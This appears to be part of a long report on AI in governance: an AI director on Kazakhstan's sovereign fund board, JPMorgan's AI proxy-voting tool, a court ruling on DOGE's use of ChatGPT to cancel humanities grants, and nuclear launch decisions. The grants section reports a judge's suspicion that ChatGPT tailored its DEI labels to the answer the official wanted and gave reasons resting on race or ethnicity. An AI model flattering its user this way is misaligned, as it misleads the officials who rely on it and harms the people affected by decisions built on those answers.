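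### Who could go to court, and who would pay

Kazakh company law lets directors and shareholders challenge board decisions in court. A director can do so if the board broke the rules of procedure and the director voted against the decision or missed the meeting. A shareholder can challenge an unlawful decision that harms the shareholder or the company. But the fund's only shareholder elected SKAI, and the human directors voted the same way it did. Read literally, the law would also let SKAI challenge decisions taken at the meeting it missed, but a program cannot sue.

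QAMS's members have no such right as shareholders, because the state owns the whole fund. A foreign company that forms a joint venture with the fund also lacks this right, even though it could lose money if a court later annulled the board's approval. Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation for such an annulment, or to ask the authorities to confirm that decisions made with SKAI are lawful. The regulator's reply will make that confirmation harder to get. The fund could easily reduce the risk by recording, for each decision, that the human directors alone formed a quorum and a majority.

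If the board approves a ruinous purchase, a court might hold the human directors liable, but SKAI has no money to pay damages. Under the AI law, everyone involved in creating and operating a system is responsible according to their role, and ordinary civil law governs compensation. The ministry could therefore be liable for a defective model, or the fund for using it carelessly. But the duty to keep software safe and secure is narrower than a director's duty to judge whether a purchase serves the company.

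### Observers, advisers and a minister

The titles other organisations have given software are a poor guide to its power. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures appointed an algorithm named VITAL to its board. Fergana News reports that VITAL could vote on investments. The firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later described it as an observer, but also said the board would not invest without its support. That amounts to a veto, which is much more power than SKAI has with one vote in eight.

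In 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi investment group, created a board position for an "AI observer", Aiden Insight. The system follows discussions and offers analysis and recommendations but has no vote. This gives the directors most of the benefit Samruk-Kazyna hopes for, without the legal problems over quorum and ballots.

In September 2025 Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's website, as a minister who would handle public procurement. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating Diella. Albania therefore had a person accountable for the system from the start, whereas Kazakhstan elected SKAI as a director in its own right.

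### What Delaware lets directors rely on

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must be natural persons, so an AI system cannot hold a board seat. Directors also cannot let someone else cast their votes. They can delegate much work to managers but must still direct the company, so a board could let software prepare a decision but not make it.

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers, employees or board committees, or on outside experts the company chose with reasonable care. An AI system is not an expert in this sense because it is not a person. But if a finance chief uses one to value a port at $400 million and presents the result to the board, the directors can probably rely on the finance chief's report. Their position would be weaker if they knew the finance chief couldn't explain the figure.

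In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, based mainly on a 20-minute talk by its chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent for failing to inform themselves. Directors who approved the purchase of the port after reading only an AI summary would be taking a similar risk.

However, Delaware soon let companies adopt charters that spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Bad faith includes making no real effort to monitor the company's most important risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's case proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, who allegedly had no board-level system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. By the same logic, a company that lets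 AI run a critical part of its business would need a way for the board to find out when the AI fails.

### Will human boards become redundant?

Some human oversight may eventually stop being useful. The law professor Frank Fagan argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) that companies give managers discretion because nobody can foresee every situation. If a machine can calculate the best decision, that discretion is worth less. Owners could move automated operations into separate entities and let machines do even the big-picture monitoring. The duties of care and loyalty would then matter less, and a manager would resemble a trustee who looks after property. Fagan limits this prediction to certain domains and accepts that machines can't calculate every company decision as long as some changes are unforeseeable.

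Someone must bear liability, and a program can't, but it doesn't follow, as is often argued, that a human has to review each decision. The law could make the owner of an automated company pay for any harm it causes and require insurance, even if nobody supervised it. Private owners who stood to lose their own money would then have good reason to check the program, or to stop checking if the checks cost more than they saved.

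That incentive is weaker at Samruk-Kazyna because the losses fall on the state and ultimately on the public, who did not choose SKAI and can't sell their share in the fund.

A better argument for keeping a human board at Samruk-Kazyna is that some of its decisions are political. By law the fund must raise the long-term value of its companies and also take part in socially important projects, and the prime minister wants it to buy more from domestic producers. If a Kazakh locomotive costs 10% more than a foreign one, software can estimate the cost and the number of jobs at stake, but people who can be questioned and replaced should decide how much extra the country should pay to support those jobs.

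The fund nevertheless expects AI to take part in many more decisions. In January 2026 its then chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, predicted that AI would be involved in 70% of management decisions within two years, according to Kazakhstan Today's *Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда*. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* describes plans to build AI assistants for areas including finance, investment, procurement and risk management, and to combine them into a single assistant, also named SKAI.

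These assistants could affect the fund more than SKAI's single board vote. If they help managers write a proposal and SKAI then assesses it using the same model and data, the proposal and the assessment could contain the same mistake. Human directors would then need figures and advice from outside that system.

The government appointed a new chief executive on 1 December 2026. The same day, Tokayev criticised ineffective boards of directors and gave the government a month to prepare a reform of the fund. The reform would be a good chance to make SKAI an adviser without a vote, which would end the legal dispute and still let the directors read its opinions.

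## JPMorgan's AI tool for shareholder votes

Kazakhstan's government could put an AI system on Samruk-Kazyna's board because it is the fund's only shareholder. The directors of a listed company need votes from many shareholders, and the largest are often fund managers who vote on behalf of their clients. In January 2026, J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which oversees more than $4.3 trillion, decided to replace outside advisers with an in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ, for votes at American companies. Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026) reported the decision from an internal memo.

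### What shareholders decide

Shareholders elect directors, approve or reject mergers, and vote on executives' pay. Most large investors vote by proxy, sending in instructions instead of attending the meeting. In 2025 an activist investor sought four board seats at the energy company Phillips 66. JPMorgan backed two of the investor's candidates, one of whom won a seat, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). JPMorgan also supported a pay plan worth up to $1 trillion for Tesla's chief executive, after four meetings with the company. Also in 2025, shareholders of Core Scientific voted down a takeover by CoreWeave, according to EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026).

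Few votes get as much attention as Tesla's. JPMorgan voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings in 2025, and the team that specialises in voting and talking to companies has 31 people, which works out to about 328 meetings each. If the papers for each meeting ran to 100 pages, each team member would have almost 33,000 pages to read a year, though analysts and portfolio managers help with the companies they know. BlackRock voted on 154,000 proposals in 2025, and Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) gives 190,710 for Vanguard.

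Most of these proposals are uncontroversial. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Stewart, 2026) found from the records of 50 large fund managers that management resolutions at large and mid-sized American companies won 95.6% support on average in 2025. A manager can handle most ballots by fixed rules, but it is hard to notice the few that need thought.

### Advisers' recommendations as the default

For decades, asset managers have paid proxy advisers to read the shareholder meeting papers, recommend votes and handle the paperwork. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, control more than 90% of this market, according to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026).

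Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division responsible for investment managers, said in a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, that many managers use a proxy adviser's recommendations as their default voting instructions. They can override them, but it takes effort. Such a manager is on the loop, because if she does nothing, the adviser's choice becomes her clients' vote.

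Daly accepted that the SEC had contributed to this. Its staff indicated in letters from 2004, since withdrawn, that managers could avoid their own conflicts of interest by outsourcing votes to advisers. Some managers then came to see advisers as legal protection for ordinary votes too.

The advisers' influence is hard to measure. EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress* (2026) compares shareholders' average support for pay plans that an adviser endorsed with their support for plans it opposed. Among companies in the Russell 3000 index, the gap fell from 27.7 percentage points in 2021 to 19.8 in the 2026 season. Some of that gap isn't due to the advisers' influence, since they tend to oppose plans that many investors would dislike anyway. But the fall suggests that managers were relying less on advisers well before Proxy IQ.

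JPMorgan also had reasons to drop the advisers that had little to do with the quality of its AI. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had long complained of their "undue influence", and in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review the industry. The advisers have won provisional court orders blocking laws in four states that would force them to make extra disclosures.

### What Proxy IQ does and who casts the vote

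In 2025 JPMorgan stopped showing proxy advisers' recommendations to its own staff. The January memo then announced that it would "fully eliminate any reliance on external proxy advisors" for votes on US shares, according to The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* reported that Proxy IQ would manage votes and analyse data on more than 3,000 annual meetings. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the tool would also give portfolio managers recommendations.

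In its own, more modest account, published in April, J.P. Morgan Asset Management describes in-house research that uses AI to assess filings, aggregate data and summarise research on those 3,000 meetings. The account doesn't name Proxy IQ or mention recommendations from software. The difference between research and a recommendation matters because a recommended vote, like a ready-made trade order, only needs someone's approval. The account also doesn't identify the underlying model, give an error rate or explain how staff check the output.

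Outside firms also have a larger role than the memo implies. Since 1 April 2026 JPMorgan has used no outside proxy research on American companies, except where a conflict of interest or a regulation requires it to hand over the vote. But under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), outside voting services still process its voting instructions for every company. They may also decide votes for shares that only its index funds hold, and votes on mergers on which JPMorgan's bankers are advising.

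An employee called the proxy administrator is responsible for the votes JPMorgan keeps, together with stewardship staff and portfolio managers. Some guidelines fix the vote in advance. For example, JPMorgan votes against shareholder proposals to limit how long outside directors may serve. Staff can override these guidelines if they record their reasons.

JPMorgan decides how to vote on mergers and most pay proposals case by case. The proxy administrator either passes the decision to portfolio managers or concludes that the firm's experience with similar votes is enough to decide without them. Portfolio managers may vote their clients' shares differently from one another. In 2025, JPMorgan split its vote on 2,198 proposals, about 2% of the total.

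Formally, people control the votes. The software's actual influence depends on how often a vote reaches somebody who knows the company well, and JPMorgan doesn't appear to publish that figure.

### What managers owe their clients

Under the SEC's proxy voting rule of 2003, a manager with authority over clients' votes must have written policies designed to ensure that it votes in their best interest. It must describe those policies to clients and tell them how to find out how it voted. American mutual funds must also publish their votes for the 12 months to June by the end of August each year.

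The rule does not require managers to vote every time. Daly pointed out that the SEC accepted in 2003 that a vote can cost a client more than it is worth. He suggested that some index and quantitative funds might reconsider whether to vote on certain matters.

Daly was enthusiastic about AI. He said an agent could soon review hundreds of companies' voting papers against a manager's stated values and recommend votes "pretty much, for free". He added that people need to review the output and that managers should consider "transparency, auditability, and consistency with fiduciary duties". Daly was giving his own views, so his remarks are not binding, but the duty to vote with care applies whatever tool a manager uses.

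JPMorgan's published rules look weakest on auditability. The J.P. Morgan Asset Management guidelines require the firm to keep documents that its personnel created and that were material to a vote, but it is unclear whether an AI summary counts as created by personnel. A law-firm article on Mondaq advises managers to specify which AI outputs they treat as official records. For voting, it makes sense to include every output that a voter relied on, since keeping a few pages per meeting costs almost nothing.

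### A misread merger term

In a hypothetical example, a drug company's board has agreed to a takeover that would pay shareholders $30 a share in cash, plus another $6 if regulators approve the company's main drug by 2028. JPMorgan's tool overlooks the condition and gives the price as $36. The example assumes that JPMorgan uses the tool for both annual meetings and special meetings, where shareholders vote on most mergers, although the bank describes its AI research as covering annual meetings.

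JPMorgan's analyst thinks the shares are worth $33 if the company stays independent. The offer is worth $36 only if the drug is approved. If the chance of approval is 25%, the extra payment is worth $1.50 on average and the whole offer $31.50, so JPMorgan should vote against it.

The company sends out its merger document on 11 May for a meeting on 18 June, and the tool produces a summary the same day. On 2 June the proxy administrator decides who should handle the vote. A portfolio manager who has followed the drug for years would probably spot the mistake. But the summary describes a plain cash offer at a good price, so the vote looks like one the administrator can settle from past experience. The error makes the vote look easier than it is, which makes a careful review less likely.

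JPMorgan submits its vote in favour on 12 June and can change it until the deadline, 11:59 p.m. on 17 June. If somebody finds the mistake on 19 June, the shareholders will already have approved the merger.

One manager's mistake can decide the result. If the merger needs a majority of all shares and holders of 48% support it, a vote in favor from JPMorgan, with 4%, raises the total to 52%. Real contests are sometimes this close, and *The Big Three Shift Approach to Stewardship* notes that the outcome can depend on one investor or a few.

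### Who could object before the deadline

The company never sees the summary, and since it wants the merger, it would have no reason to correct a mistake in its favour. If the tool had left out the extra $6, the company would want to object but might not learn why JPMorgan was voting against the merger. It may not find out by asking, because conversations between companies and investors have become "less candid", according to Teneo's *A Proxy Odyssey* (2026). When an adviser makes a mistake, by contrast, the company can often get the report and dispute it publicly before the vote.

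Companies can adapt their documents to the software that reads them. EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) advises them to consider how AI will interpret their disclosures. That could make documents clearer, but it could also tempt a company to repeat "up to $36 a share" in its headings and explain the condition only much later in the document.

A shareholder who opposes the merger has the best chance of exposing the error, even without knowing about it. At Core Scientific, the hedge fund Two Seas Capital held 6.2% of the shares and campaigned against the takeover. A shareholder running a similar campaign at the drug company would probably stress that the $6 is uncertain, and somebody at JPMorgan might then check the summary. Small shareholders can rarely afford such a campaign. They also have little legal claim on JPMorgan, because it owes its duty to its own clients.

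Those clients have the strongest legal position but are the last to get information. They can ask how JPMorgan voted, and its mutual funds must publish their June votes by the end of August, but neither would reveal the misread price. A client who sued would need to show that JPMorgan was careless, that its vote changed the result, and that the shares would otherwise have been worth more. Clients also have little say before the vote. *Corporate Democracy and the Intermediary Voting Dilemma* points out that neither regulations nor stewardship codes require fund managers to find out what their investors want.

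A week before the deadline, JPMorgan could send each company the facts its tool had extracted and ask for corrections. This could catch many such errors without revealing how JPMorgan planned to vote. In a disputed merger, it could send the same list to the main opponent, who would have a strong reason to correct mistakes that favored the company. The tool could also give a page number for each figure, so an employee could check the price in a minute.

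### Is an in-house model more independent?

The best argument for JPMorgan's change is that it limits how many votes one mistake can affect. If investors holding 20% of the drug company automatically followed the same adviser, a misreading by that adviser would move 20% of the votes, while a misreading by JPMorgan would move 4%. A manager that does its own research can also vote on what it knows about a company instead of applying an adviser's standard policy.

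Some evidence suggests that large managers decide for themselves how to vote. Morningstar found that the ten largest American managers, including JPMorgan, voted very differently from the next 40, which it called "the opposite of coordinated activity". But its data end in June 2025, so they cannot show that AI makes managers more independent. JPMorgan's funds have since had to publish their votes for the year to June 2026. Comparing them with the previous year's votes would help show whether JPMorgan's voting changed after it adopted the tool, though not whether it improved.

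JPMorgan publishes its voting guidelines, so the charge that its criteria are hidden is only partly right. Under the guidelines, for example, it will generally withhold its vote from a director who misses more than a quarter of meetings without a valid excuse. But outsiders can't see which facts the software selects when the guidelines call for judgement, as they do for mergers. An adviser's report goes to many clients, any of whom might notice an error, so JPMorgan's change probably makes each mistake harder to find, though also less damaging.

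Managers could also lose their independence again by using similar models. Three managers might, for example, use tools that each misread a certain kind of clause 2% of the time. If the errors are unrelated, all three tools will misread the same clause about once in 125,000 cases. If the tools share an underlying model and always fail on the same clauses, this will happen once in 50 cases. The managers would then make the same voting mistake, as clients of a single adviser might, but there would be no shared report for anyone to criticise.

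So far the evidence for this danger is indirect. Paul, Weiss' *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* reports that institutional investors already use AI to review companies' voting papers, and Teneo predicts that most large ones will use it in place of advisers by 2030. Neither source shows that these investors rely on the same model. Investors who stay with an adviser may not avoid the problem, because ISS and Glass Lewis are also turning to AI, according to A&O Shearman. Zonebourse's *JPMorgan se détourne des cabinets de conseil en vote* reports that Glass Lewis also plans to end its standard recommendations by 2027. The SEC could test for shared errors directly by asking the largest managers and both advisers to run their tools on the same hundred merger documents and comparing the mistakes.

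## The US humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

JPMorgan's clients can find out how it voted on a merger, but not what its software wrote about the deal. American scholars who lost public grants in April 2025 knew even less at first. They sued, and a court made the government hand over spreadsheets containing ChatGPT's reasons for labelling their projects "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), which the new administration wanted to stop funding.

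The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that Congress created in 1965 to support scholars, museums, archives and public education. Between 1 and 3 April 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office, ended more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge Colleen McMahon in New York ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no power to make them. Her opinion draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to give an unusually full account of how officials used a chatbot to make decisions.

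### How the agency normally awards and ends grants

Normally, a panel of experts reviews an application to the NEH, staff make a recommendation, the National Council on the Humanities makes its own, and the agency's chair then decides. The council includes 26 private citizens appointed by the president. By law, the chair must wait for the council's recommendation, except on some small grants or when the council takes too long. Chairs have followed the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time.

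Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor at Pennsylvania State University, won a $60,000 NEH grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the international trade in antiquities. She says the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it. DOGE cancelled the grant on 3 April 2025, before it was due to start on 1 May.

Before 2025 the agency almost never terminated a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, and in the examples he remembered, the recipient had broken the grant's terms. He knew of none made because a new administration disliked the topic.

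### Three weeks from first meeting to cancellation

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. NEH staff began checking the grants awarded since President Biden took office. On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that both came from tech backgrounds and had joined DOGE through allies of Elon Musk. They were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants.

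ChatGPT did one of the jobs that led to the cancellations, and people did the rest:

| Job | Who did it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | NEH staff | Rated each grant high, medium, low or "not applicable" for DEI and related subjects. |
| Keyword search | Fox | Searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and made lists of "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". |
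| DEI labels | ChatGPT, prompted by Fox | Answered yes or no for each description and gave a short reason. |
| Final lists | Fox and Cavanaugh | Combined the staff ratings with ChatGPT's answers and added more grants that staff had rated "not applicable". |
| Objections | Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman | Asked DOGE to spare some grants. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. |
| Letters | Fox | Sent most of the cancellations on 2 April, under McDonald's name. |

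Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants that DOGE could end among those NEH staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted in each project's short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for an answer of less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications, the expert reviews or the projects' websites.

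Asking ChatGPT whether a grant related to DEI "at all" made a yes more likely. Trump's order was narrower. It told agencies to identify recipients of money to "provide or advance" DEI programmes. A history of segregation is not a DEI programme, but it is easy to argue that it relates to DEI. The yes-or-no format also discarded the staff's distinction between high, medium and low.

ChatGPT answered yes for recordings of Boston Pops concerts, an edition of ancient Roman laws and a study of how the plastics industry changed city building codes. McMahon suspected that it had inferred which answer Fox wanted and generated reasons to match. She may be right, but she cited no test of this, and ChatGPT answered no for some descriptions. A broad question with no definition could alone explain many of the strange answers. A researcher could test this by giving ChatGPT the same descriptions with a clear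 definition and comparing the answers, although a current version may not behave like the one Fox used.

### What the 97% refers to

The reported figure of 97% does not appear in the opinion, but it matches the numbers there. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. The 97% is the share of these grants that DOGE marked for cancellation by all its methods, not the share that ChatGPT labelled DEI or the share that it labelled wrongly.

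DOGE ended 1,057 grants because they were labeled as DEI. The final lists combined the staff's ratings with ChatGPT's answers, and the opinion gives no separate totals, so it is unclear how many grants DOGE ended because of ChatGPT alone.

Grants gained little protection when ChatGPT answered that they were unrelated to DEI. About 420 of the grants on the cancellation lists had no DEI label, and if the 40 that survived had none either, DOGE spared only 9% of the unlabelled grants. An answer that a grant was related to DEI was enough to end it, since Cavanaugh testified that nothing related to DEI could be on the list of grants to keep.

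This makes ChatGPT look less important to the outcome than the prompt alone would suggest. McDonald testified that the aim was as much of a "clean slate" as possible, and Cavanaugh had already sent him a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants" on the day of the first meeting. Without ChatGPT, DOGE might well have cancelled most of the same grants. The chatbot's main contribution may have been to quickly produce hundreds of written reasons for cancellations that Fox and Cavanaugh already wanted.

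### The chairman's objection and the letters

Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the reasons on the list, but he noticed that some of them made no sense. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was "no justification" for cancelling a grant where the stated reason showed no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision", although by law only the chairman could have had the authority to make it.

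McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon rejected this because McDonald's emails contradicted it and because he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and ended others. McDonald had allowed DOGE to use his name on the letters, but Fox and his colleagues wrote them, typed in the signature and sent them from an address outside the agency.

One version of the letter said that the grants no longer served the agency's priorities and that the recipients had materially failed to comply with the grants' terms. DOGE had not checked compliance. The letter did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, and it gave McDonald's email address for "only urgent questions". A scholar could not dispute ChatGPT's description of her project because she did not know ChatGPT had written one. The agency's staff could not always help either. Its chief information officer wrote to one recipient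 that NEH staff "didn't realize it was happening".

### The anthology of Soviet Jewish fiction

One of the cancelled grants supported *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. According to the description in the spreadsheet, the project addressed how to bear witness, remember the victims and go on living after such destruction.

ChatGPT answered yes, on the grounds that the project "explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust in the USSR" and highlights witnessing, memory and resilience. This is an accurate summary of the book but an incomplete reason for calling it DEI, because the only connection it gives to diversity, equity or inclusion is that the writers were Jewish. The answer also exceeds the 120-character limit that Fox had set.

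The NEH's reviewers had already considered whether the anthology deserved public money. Fox did not ask ChatGPT to repeat their assessment, and it could not have done so from a short description.

Whether the label was wrong depends on how DEI is defined, and Fox never supplied a definition. If DEI means programmes that help disadvantaged groups into jobs and institutions, an anthology of fiction is not DEI. If it means any work about a minority, the label is correct, but then the government ended the grant because the book was about Jews. McMahon put the anthology among the projects with at least some logical connection to the themes the administration disliked. Whether a label was accurate did not affect her ruling, because DOGE ended the grant either way.

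Two grants for veterans show more clearly how ethnicity affected the labels. One would have paid for discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT labelled it DEI. The other brought together veterans, serving soldiers and residents of West Texas to discuss literature about war. ChatGPT said this one was not DEI because it "focuses on veterans". The projects differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, and a single pair could be a fluke. But the judge found hundreds of cases in which the written reason rested solely on race, sex or another protected characteristic.

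### Why the cancellations were unlawful

Government lawyers defended the cuts as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). Judge McMahon ruled against the government on three independent grounds.

The court ruled that DOGE had no authority over the grants, because Congress gave the power to award them to the agency's chair and no law gave DOGE the power to end them. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". The ruling on DOGE's authority would apply even if Fox and Cavanaugh had used no software.

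The cancellations also violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may not punish people for their views by withdrawing a benefit, even one they had no right to receive. The government replied that it does not have to pay for every kind of speech, citing cases such as *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on what family-planning projects could do with federal money.

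The judge thought that case was different because Congress had written the limit on abortion funding into the law. Congress had instead told the NEH to support humanities work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture. She also found that the grants pay for scholars' own speech, not a government message. A new administration can set new priorities for future grants within the law, but DOGE had ended existing grants for their perceived views or their association with Biden.

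The third ground was equal protection, the rule against unjustified discrimination by the government. Fox's keywords and ChatGPT's reasons sorted grants by characteristics including race, religion, sex and sexual orientation. The government needs an exceptionally strong justification to classify people by race or religion. The government cited merit and reducing waste, but the judge found no evidence that anyone at DOGE had compared the projects' merit, and a project's focus on Black or Jewish history does not show that it wastes money.

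### Why ChatGPT's answers counted as the government's

The government also argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this, holding that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that there was no distinction to draw between ChatGPT and the government.

DOGE picked the tool, wrote the prompt, set the test and adopted the results. Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into the lists of grants to cancel. He called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name one grant that he had kept after reading ChatGPT's reason and disagreeing with it. The judge concluded that there had been no meaningful review.

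When lawyers questioned Fox under oath, he defended some of the labels. ChatGPT had answered yes for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, the worst incident of anti-Black violence during Reconstruction, after the American Civil War. Fox agreed with the label because the film was "focused on a singular race". His agreement made it even harder to present the classification as ChatGPT's alone.

The judge's reasoning is convincing. If the government's argument had succeeded, an official could get around the Constitution by asking a chatbot to apply a test that the official may not. Her approach also avoids a weakness of the majority's test in *Quoine*. That test depends on what a programmer knew, so it could favour a firm that doesn't understand its own model. Fox did not know what ChatGPT meant by DEI, but the government was still responsible because it acted on the answers.

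This case was easier than some future ones will be, because the unlawful test was written into the prompt. In a harder case, an agency might ask a chatbot to rank projects by scholarly merit, and the chatbot might consistently rank projects on Black history lower, giving "narrow scope" as the reason. The ranking would still count as the agency's own. But to win an equal protection claim against a policy that is neutral on its face, rejected scholars would have to prove that officials meant to discriminate, not just that the results were unequal. They might never notice the pattern, since each would see only one rejection.

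### No general right to human review

The lack of human review mattered because it helped to show that DOGE had adopted ChatGPT's answers as its own. The ruling does not entitle people to human review of every government decision made with AI. Fox would still have violated the First Amendment if he had read every application and then cancelled the same grants because of their viewpoint. The judge treated NEH staff's ratings as part of the same unlawful process.

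The plaintiffs challenged the method more directly by arguing that ending grants en masse, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how federal agencies make decisions. McMahon did not decide this claim. Recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear it, and the plaintiffs did not need it to win. Her judgment therefore does not settle whether an agency may end a grant because of a one-sentence answer from a chatbot.

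That question would matter if an agency used the same method with a lawful test. Suppose the NEH's chair, who has the authority that DOGE lacked, asks ChatGPT which recipients have failed to file a required financial report, and ends their grants. ChatGPT misses a report that a small museum did file. The museum loses its grant through a mistake, but nobody has punished it for its views or discriminated by race, so this ruling would give it little help. It might well still win, but it would have to rely on its grant agreement, the regulations on objecting to a termination, the Administrative Procedure Act or the federal rules on agencies' use of AI.

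### How the plaintiffs found the prompts

Three scholarly associations sued on 1 May 2025. The Authors Guild and seven scholars and writers sued on 12 May, and the judge combined the cases. In July she temporarily suspended the cancellations because she found that the plaintiffs were likely to win their free speech claim. She did not yet have detailed evidence about DOGE's role or the use of ChatGPT, and she did not think the plaintiffs had shown that they were likely to win their claim that DOGE lacked authority. By May 2026 she considered the evidence for that claim overwhelming.

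The difference came from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision. They contained nothing about how the grants were chosen, and nothing about keywords or AI. On 18 December the judge ordered a proper search. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she also overruled the government's objections to the plaintiffs questioning DOGE staff and agency officials under oath.

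The government handed over about 3,700 documents in January 2026 but withheld 96 that it considered privileged. In February the judge ordered it to hand those over too. On 6 March the plaintiffs used the records and testimony to ask for judgment without a trial (American Historical Association, *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit*, 2026). They won two months later, 13 months after the cancellations.

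Fox had kept the grant descriptions and ChatGPT's answers side by side in a spreadsheet, so the plaintiffs could compare them for each grant. If he had saved only the yeses and noes, the veterans' grants and the anthology would have been much weaker evidence. DOGE staff and McDonald also used the messaging app Signal, and some of their messages were automatically deleted. The judge criticised this but imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to hide evidence.

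Discovery can reveal a lot about how an AI decision was made, but only people who already have a plausible legal claim can use it. The plaintiffs had one before they saw the spreadsheets, because the president's orders were public and more than a thousand people had received nearly identical letters. A company whose shares Norway's wealth fund quietly sells has no similar evidence on which to base a claim. The plaintiffs also had the backing of national associations and could sue on behalf of all the affected recipients. A scholar with a single $60,000 grant could hardly have paid for a year of litigation against the federal government.

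### What the court ordered and what remains unpaid

McMahon declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw the letters and inform everyone affected. She permanently barred it from ending the same grants on the same or similar grounds. The government also may not use the cancellations as a reason to spend the money elsewhere. The NEH can still end an individual grant for a lawful reason.

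The judge did not order the government to pay anyone immediately. To enforce a payment, a recipient may have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money under government contracts. William Goldstein, for example, had received $50,000 of a $60,000 grant for a biography of the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer. The judgment restores his grant but does not itself require the NEH to send him the last $10,000, which was due in July 2025. The year in which Kadetsky was supposed to write her book had ended a week before the judgment.

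The plaintiffs' lawyers asked the judge to set aside 15% of the payments for their possible fees, and on 5 August she set aside 2.5%, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On a full payment of $60,000, 2.5% would be $1,500.

The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still pending in late August. One of its main arguments before McMahon was that the whole dispute belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. She disagreed because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution, not their grant agreements, and because that court has no general power to order the government to stop acting unlawfully. If the Second Circuit accepts the government's argument, it could overturn the judgment without deciding whether the government is responsible for what ChatGPT wrote.

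## The commitment to keep nuclear launch decisions with humans

Nobody can reverse a nuclear launch the way a court could restore the humanities grants a year after DOGE cancelled them, so any limit on what software may decide has to exist beforehand. Most nuclear-armed states have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The promises differ in wording and leave a good deal of room for software to influence a leader's decision.

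### From the sensor to the launch

An American response to a missile attack has five stages. Satellites and radars detect a launch, officers assess whether it is a real attack, the military presents options, the president gives an order, and crews check that the order is genuine and carry it out.

American early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to spot and track possible missiles, and human operators interpret the results (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was likely to be a missile.

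AI is moving towards the assessment stage. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections that analysts might miss. Agahi adds that software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect when a warning came from a faulty sensor.

Much less is public about the later stages. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence authorisation act, the U.S. Congress welcomed AI that could make planning more efficient and early-warning networks more secure. A policy brief from the European Leadership Network (2025) reports that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France are considering AI for functions that might directly or indirectly affect nuclear decisions.

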